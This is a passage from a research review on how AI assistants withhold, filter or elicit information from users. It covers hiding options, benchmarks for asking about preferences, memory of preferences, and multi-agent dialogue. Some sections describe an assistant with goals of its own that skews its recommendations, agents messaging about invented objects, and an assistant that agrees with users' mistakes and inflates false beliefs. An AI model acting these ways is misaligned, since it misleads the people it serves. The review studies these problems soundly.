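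*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, works out what a teacher should withhold when preparing a student for an exam. Each statement on the exam is true, false or uncertain, and the student's score depends on how close their answer is to the correct one. If attention takes the student little effort, the teacher should tell them everything. If it takes somewhat more effort, the teacher should present some true or false statements as uncertain, and if it takes more still, present uncertain statements as leaning one way. The student then learns less than the teacher knows, but focuses more on what matters most and scores higher.

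Advice can also stop people from finding things out for themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, consider a doctor who receives free advice from an AI and can then order further tests at a cost. The treatment helps a lot in one condition, slightly in another, and does harm in a third. The advice can leave the doctor sure enough to skip valuable tests, and the final decisions are then worse on average than with no advice. They prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible conditions, whatever the payoffs and for a broad class of testing costs.

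Both groups of researchers judge only the quality of the decision, not the effort it takes. A student who would rather study less, or a doctor with a full waiting room, might reasonably prefer information that takes less effort to use, even if it leads to a slightly worse decision.

### Hiding products in a shop

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding information has a clear downside. A person chooses one of five products. Each product has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees one score for each product, and the assistant sees the other score for some of them. The assistant then hides a fixed number of products, and the person chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the scores they can see.

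The assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest scores on its own side, counting any score it can't see as 0.5. This removes products that are probably bad, but it may also remove the one that the person rightly likes best. For people at the two extremes of rationality, the average reward follows from simple arithmetic:

| Products hidden | Perfect chooser, assistant sees no scores | Perfect chooser, assistant sees five scores | Random chooser, assistant sees five scores |
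|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

An assistant that knows nothing should not hide any products. If it sees all five of its scores, it should hide two or three products from a person who always chooses perfectly. It should hide four from one who chooses at random, which amounts to making the choice for them.

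The simulations covered cases between these extremes, with 30,000 rounds for each setting, and showed the same pattern. The more scores the assistant saw, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. When the assistant saw two scores and the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four products, even though it knew less than the person. No people took part, and Emmons and colleagues list tests with real people as future work.

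The assistant in this game can hide products but can't describe them, so hiding is a substitute for talking, as it was with the version list. If the assistant could tell a perfect chooser all five of its scores, the average reward would be 1.48, more than any amount of hiding achieves.

### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues chose the word "interference" because they think it differs from deception. A person's beliefs are *calibrated* if, for example, the things they consider 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows how the game works and which policy the assistant follows can always form calibrated beliefs, even if the assistant interferes. Interference can leave such a person less certain without misleading them.

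Suppose version 7 isn't on the filtered version list. A person who knows about the filter infers that the version is unavailable or incompatible, and correctly estimates a 1 in 3 chance that it is available, while someone who takes the list at face value puts the chance at zero.

Both people will install a working version, so the filter helps them equally with this task. But the second person now has a false belief, and may not look for version 7 on another machine where it would work. Filtering therefore helps whether or not the person knows the policy, but the claim that it isn't deceptive depends on the person knowing it. Emmons and colleagues emphasise that the person can act "as if no interference is happening". This makes the filter easy to use, but a person misled by the filter would act the same way.

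To meet this requirement, the person needs only to assign calibrated probabilities to the policies the assistant might have, not to be certain which one it has. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, the person also needs to know the rule for those changes. Even so, few people could state the policy of any software they use. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell people about any interference and let them override it. For example, a line under the list saying "3 incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them, would let the person keep the benefit of the filter without the false belief.

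### If the assistant has other goals

All these results assume that the assistant wants what the person wants. If their goals differ, the person can know the assistant's policy, have perfectly calibrated beliefs and still gain nothing from its advice.

Suppose 30% of software upgrades are useful, and a person wants to install only those. Without advice, they install none and are right 70% of the time. The assistant knows which upgrades are useful but wants the person to install as many as possible. It recommends every useful upgrade and 3 in 7 of the useless ones, so it recommends 60% of all upgrades, and half of those are useful. A person who knows this is indifferent between following a recommendation and ignoring it. If they follow the recommendations, they install 60% of upgrades and are still right only 70% of the time. With an assistant that shared their goal, they would be right every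 time.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies this situation with many yes-or-no facts. The person wants to guess as many as possible correctly, and the assistant wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the facts are independent, the person gains nothing from an assistant that pursues its own goal optimally. If the facts are related, the person may gain something, but at most half of what they would gain from complete information. For example, someone who would guess 60 out of 100 correctly without help could reach 80 at best. The person's score can never be more than 50% higher than it would be without help, and in the paper's most favourable example it is about 26% higher.

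These limits apply to a person who knows the assistant's policy and discounts its advice accordingly. Someone who trusted the assistant completely could do worse than with no advice. If it recommended every upgrade and they installed every one, they would be right only 30% of the time.

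## Language-model assistants: asking users what they want and keeping beliefs in step

The assistant that displayed a false GPU node could have asked which kind of node the person preferred. A language model can put almost any question into words, but it still has to work out which questions need asking. *ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well language models shop and book travel for users who don't state all their preferences at the start. It includes four kinds of preference:

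| Preference | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The user needs a certain shoe size but hasn't mentioned it | Ask |
| Flexible | The user would like a non-GMO protein powder but could accept another | Find out what the user will give up |
| Unachievable | The user wants strawberry flavour, which is unavailable, and would settle for vanilla | Report the problem and agree on an alternative |
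| Not yet formed | The user has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, but wants them on learning about them | Mention the feature |

In the 100 shopping scenarios, the agent searches about 1.2 million products for a user with five preferences on average. In the 100 travel scenarios, it makes two to four bookings for a user with 11 preferences on average, choosing each from about 14 options. For each travel preference that can't be met, the researchers added a decoy that meets all the user's other preferences but not the fallback for that one. An agent that never discusses the fallback can't tell the decoy from the right option.

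GPT-5.1 plays the users according to written rules. It reveals a withheld preference only if the agent asks about it, a fallback only if the agent reports that the first choice is unavailable, and an unformed preference only if the agent mentions that exact feature. A second call to a language model checks each reply against these rules and can have it rewritten up to five times.

An outcome's score is the average of its scores on each of the user's preferences. Suppose a user wants a dairy-free, gluten-free, non-GMO strawberry protein powder in a 19-serving pack for at most $45. A powder that isn't non-GMO still earns 0.4 for that preference, and vanilla earns full marks because strawberry is unavailable. If an agent buys a vanilla powder that isn't non-GMO and comes in the wrong pack size, but is otherwise right, the outcome scores (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 1 + 0 + 1)/6, or 0.73, and doesn't count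 as meeting all the preferences.

### More questions without better results

The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met every preference in about a quarter of the shopping scenarios and a fifth of the travel ones:

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with every preference met | 25.7% | 21.0% |
| Average score for withheld preferences | 0.80 | 0.88 |
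| For flexible preferences | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| For unachievable preferences | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| For preferences not yet formed | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because missing one still earns some credit.

The researchers also tried a prompt that makes the agent declare at each step whether it is unsure about a relevant preference. If it is unsure, it must message the user. Otherwise, it must take an action such as a search or a booking. This prompt did not consistently improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's results. With it, the model met every preference in 29.1% of shopping scenarios and 19.0% of travel ones. When booking travel, it sent an average of 7.5 messages instead of 4.5, but its score for withheld preferences stayed the same. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it often ran out of turns, and the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 96% to 23%.

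Some of the difficulty with unformed preferences comes from the simulated users. In the researchers' checks, GPT-5.1, playing the user, revealed such a preference only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel when the agent had mentioned the right feature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the shopping purchases, including its own. Fixed rules scored the travel bookings, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.80. These results don't show what the latest assistants can do, since there are newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is included in a different shopping test described below.

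### When is a question worth asking?

An agent that asks about everything wastes the user's time, and one that asks about nothing has to guess. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this trade-off. A task has n details, each with two possible versions. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but on each detail a user departs from their group's taste with probability p. The assistant knows the sizes of the groups and the value of p, but not which group this user belongs to. The user knows only their own tastes. If the assistant asks about k details and guesses B of the others wrongly, the user's utility is

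n − k − B

Each question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong detail. If the groups are the same size, an assistant that asks nothing gets half the details right, for an average utility of n/2. If it asks about one detail and fills in the rest to match, the average is

(n − 1)[(1 − p)² + p²]

The term in square brackets is the probability that two details match, meaning that the user either follows the group's taste on both or departs from it on both. With three or more details, asking one question is worthwhile when p is low. As p approaches one half, the assistant learns almost nothing about the other details from the answer, so guessing is better.

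The same arithmetic can describe a series of tasks. Suppose half of users usually like long, polite emails and half usually like short, direct ones. If the assistant asks about the first email, it gets that one right instead of half right on average, a gain of 0.5. If users depart from their usual style 10% of the time, the answer also raises its accuracy on each later email from 50% to 82%, a gain of 0.32. The table shows the total gain before subtracting the cost of the question:

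| Number of emails | Users depart from their style 10% of the time | Users depart from it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 3.38 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 9.78 | 1.08 |

If answering the question annoys a user as much as one wrong email does, it is worth asking from the third email on for consistent users, but only from the 27th on for inconsistent ones.

### Users with unusual tastes

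Park and colleagues find that an assistant that maximises average utility often shouldn't ask users what they want when one group of users is much larger than the other. Suppose 90% of users usually like long emails, the rest usually like short ones, and everyone wants the opposite 10% of the time. An assistant that always writes long emails is right 82% of the time. If a user asks for a short one, that user is equally likely to be in the minority or to be a majority user making an exception, so the assistant has no reason to change its later guesses. Asking one question therefore adds only 0.18 correct emails on average, however many emails follow.

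The assistant changes its guess only after two requests for short emails. Asking two questions is worthwhile if there are at least 31 emails. If the assistant asks the second question only after an unusual first answer, 18 emails are enough. With fewer than 18, it does best on average by never asking, although users in the minority then get the style they want only 10% of the time.

An assistant designed to reduce such inequality may need to ask more questions. Park and colleagues tested this with existing data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to guess which two kinds each person liked best, with 0.3 points deducted for each question. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As the researchers gave more weight to the people who did worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

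The scoring weakens this result, however. Everyone has exactly two favourites among the ten kinds, so an assistant that asks nothing and guesses that none is a favourite makes only two mistakes and gives everyone a utility of 8. Asking about all ten gives everyone 7, so asking nothing would score higher and be just as equal. But nobody would want a sushi assistant that always guesses "none of them", which suggests that the score should penalise a missed favourite more than a wrongly suggested one.

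### Turning answers into rules

To reuse a user's answer, an assistant must recognise where it applies. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) describe CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into written rules, such as "always serve drinks cold". CLIPR first looks at example tasks to see which preferences would affect its choices. It then asks about those preferences, writes the rules, and consults them for each later decision. If its accuracy drops unexpectedly, it can ask again and revise a rule, but it keeps the revision only if the new rules fit past decisions at least as well as the old ones.

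In a study with 30 people, CLIPR asked up to five opening questions and then made choices in 55 kitchen-style scenarios. It chose correctly in 84% of familiar situations, compared with 70% for GATE, a method that keeps the conversation itself instead of writing rules. In unfamiliar situations the figures were 87% and 85%, not a significant difference. CLIPR also asks further questions after its accuracy drops, which may explain some of its advantage. After each decision, the person has to say whether the choice was right, and the count of opening questions doesn't include this work.

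The rules were often useful to other language models too, so a person might not have to answer the same questions again after switching assistants. But Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same. If someone starts to prefer hot drinks, a rule reflecting that change will fit their past choices badly, and CLIPR may reject it.

### Preferences people haven't formed yet

A first-time hiker who wants boots can answer a question about price. They may be unable to answer one about lug depth, the depth of the tread, because they don't know what it does. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that assistants should help people form such preferences and not just ask about them. Drawing on a distinction from economics, they divide a product's features into three types:

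- *Search* features, such as price, for which a question is enough
- *Experience* features, which people can judge only after seeing examples
- *Credence* features, such as the difference between two fabrics, which people can judge only after an explanation

A feature's type can vary from person to person. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. This shows that people often want help before answering, but the study counted any written preference as a success, so it doesn't show that the help led to better choices.

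They then built a test called CoShop, with 100 simulated users for each of three kinds of product: clothes, films and books. Each user has a hidden target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. At first, the user knows only a few of the features they want. They learn about another feature only when the assistant asks, shows an example or gives an explanation, whichever suits that feature's type. After up to five turns, the assistant searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then.

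Given all the preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time. When it had to help the user form them, the user picked the target only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 did equally well on average, but its score more than doubled, to 57.0%, when questions alone could reveal every preference. The highest score for any kind of product was 56%, which GPT-5.2 achieved on clothes.

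This is partly because the models asked questions and showed examples but almost never explained anything. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said. The examples were often uninformative too, because the models described features users already knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%. Assistants could therefore improve without asking more questions.

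### Discovering a preference or creating one?

An assistant that helps someone form a preference can also influence what that preference is. Suppose one pair of boots has better grip and another is lighter. The hiker may pick the first pair if the assistant explains grip, and the second if it explains weight. Both explanations could be true, and the hiker could give a sincere reason for either choice.

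CoShop fixes the hidden target before the conversation starts, so it can't detect this influence. An explanation can help the simulated user recognise the target but can't change what they want. Real shoppers have no such target to check against, and a customer may have bought an item because of good advertising. ACCORD also fixes unformed preferences in advance, so mentioning a feature can only reveal a preference that the researchers wrote.

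Dandekar and colleagues' standard for showing raters a video of an AI could also apply to explanations. An explanation would be fair if its facts were representative of what matters to the decision. An assistant that explained both grip and weight would meet this standard, but one that a shop had set up to mention only the features of expensive boots would not. Researchers could test for influence by giving similar people different accurate explanations and checking whether their choices differ. The sweater study reports whether people could state a preference after an explanation, but not whether a different explanation would have changed that preference.

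An assistant should explain despite this risk. A hiker who hears nothing about grip may buy unsuitable boots, and whichever boots the assistant shows first will influence the hiker anyway. But the assistant shouldn't treat a preference it has just helped to form as one the person has always held, especially if it will store that preference.

### Remembering preferences across sessions

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant can learn and remember how a person likes to work. They simulated 100 users, each with three preferences about the assistant's behaviour, such as wanting brief answers or several options to choose from. Each user worked through 20 problems in each of five sets of mathematics, logic, general-knowledge and medical questions, one problem per session, for a total of 10,000 sessions with each assistant.

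After every session, the assistant writes down what it has learned about the user's preferences. It sees these notes at the start of the next session, and a language model picks out the relevant parts as the conversation goes on. Averaged over all five sets, the results were:

| Assistant | Problems solved | Corrections by the user per session |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B without memory | 41.8% | 2.98 |
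| Llama 3.3 70B with memory | 46.4% | 1.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B without memory | 36.2% | 2.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with memory | 35.2% | 2.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with memory, trained to write better notes | 39.6% | 2.01 |

Memory helped the larger model, but it helped the smaller one only after training. The training rewarded notes that covered everything the user had corrected and added nothing false. The number of corrections for Llama 3.3 70B fell fastest in the first five sessions.

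The simulated users make memory look more useful for solving problems than it might be in practice. They ignore correct information if they don't like how the assistant presents it, whereas a real person who wanted a short answer could still learn from a long one. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this and say the rule helps them isolate the effect of following preferences.

They also ran a study with 19 people, who each had three sessions with a standard assistant and three with one that had memory. By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. In the group that mixed writing, mathematics and coding, it took 4 turns with memory and 8 without. But participants felt that the personalisation worked less well across different kinds of task, and that remembered preferences had less effect than ones they restated. Participants were following preferences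 adopted for the study, so the results don't show how well an assistant can learn a person's own habits.

### When conversation drives beliefs apart

A conversation can also change what each side believes about the world. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, studied two AI agents doing household tasks in a simulator, with no human participants. One was a four-legged robot and the other had a humanoid body. They started in different rooms, and each had information only about the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. In some conditions they could send each other messages in ordinary language.

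The researchers counted an agent as believing in every object it had seen or its partner had mentioned. They measured agreement by dividing the number of objects both agents believed in by the number at least one believed in. Suppose each agent has seen ten objects, eight of them the same. Together they have seen 12, so agreement is 8/12, or 0.67. If the robot mentions one object that only it has seen, agreement rises to 9/12, or 0.75. If it also mentions four objects that neither has seen, the humanoid now believes in four more objects that the robot doesn't, and agreement falls to 9/16, or 0.56.

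Something similar happened in the experiment. Between 60% and 69% of the references in the agents' messages were to things that neither agent had seen. The main results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

| | No messages | Each message uses up a turn | Messages are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 71% | 53% | 41% |
| Agents chose the same action at once | 94% | 2% | 22% |
| Overlap in what they had seen | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
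| Overlap in beliefs | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Effect of messages on agreement | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| The same, leaving out things neither had seen | 0 | +0.19 | +0.06 |

When the agents could send messages, they almost stopped duplicating each other's work, but they completed fewer tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also completed fewer tasks with messages than without. Making messages free didn't solve the problem. The agents sent about three and a half times as many and often repeated nearly identical status updates.

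The last row of the table suggests that accurate messages bring beliefs closer together, but it comes from recalculating the results without the ungrounded references. It doesn't show what would have happened if the agents had sent only accurate messages. Some of those references may also have been reasonable plans involving objects the agents expected to find. The measure also adds an invented object to the listener's beliefs but not to the speaker's. If both agents believed in the object, they would agree but both be wrong.

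The completion figures are uncertain as well. The paper gives the number of tasks as both 80 and 100, and the reported rates don't match a whole number of completed tasks out of either total. All three models are also several generations old.

### If the assistant agrees with a mistake

The two agents' beliefs diverged because of invented objects, but an assistant can also share a person's mistake or go along with it. ACCORD tests a simple version of this problem with unachievable preferences. A user who asks for strawberry powder may think it is available, and the agent has to tell them it isn't. In travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.61 on these preferences and GPT-4.1 scored 0.42. A low score could mean that the agent noticed the problem and kept quiet, or that it never discovered the preference. Correcting someone about what is in stock is also easier than correcting a belief they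 want to defend.

Repeated agreement could make a false belief much stronger. Suppose a person is 70% sure that the café is closed, when it is in fact open. They ask an assistant that agrees with whatever they suggest, but they think it is right 80% of the time. If they treat each reply as independent evidence, each agreement multiplies the odds of "closed" by four:

| Times the assistant has agreed | Person's belief that the café is closed |
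|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 99% |

None of the replies contains evidence. A person who knew the assistant always agrees would stay at 70%. One who thought it had a real opinion, but realised it was repeating itself, would stop at 90%. Any increase beyond that comes from the same correlation neglect that can make people misuse advice. These figures describe an imagined person who follows Bayes' rule, and real people may respond more or less strongly.

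Agreeing with a person's false belief also makes it harder for the assistant to learn what they like. As in the first café example, it may mistake the belief that the café is closed for a dislike of the café. If it has memory, it will then leave the café out of later suggestions, so the person has fewer chances to discover the mistake. If the assistant instead says the café is open and gives its source, the person can check. Like the answer about emails, the correction is useful on every later visit.
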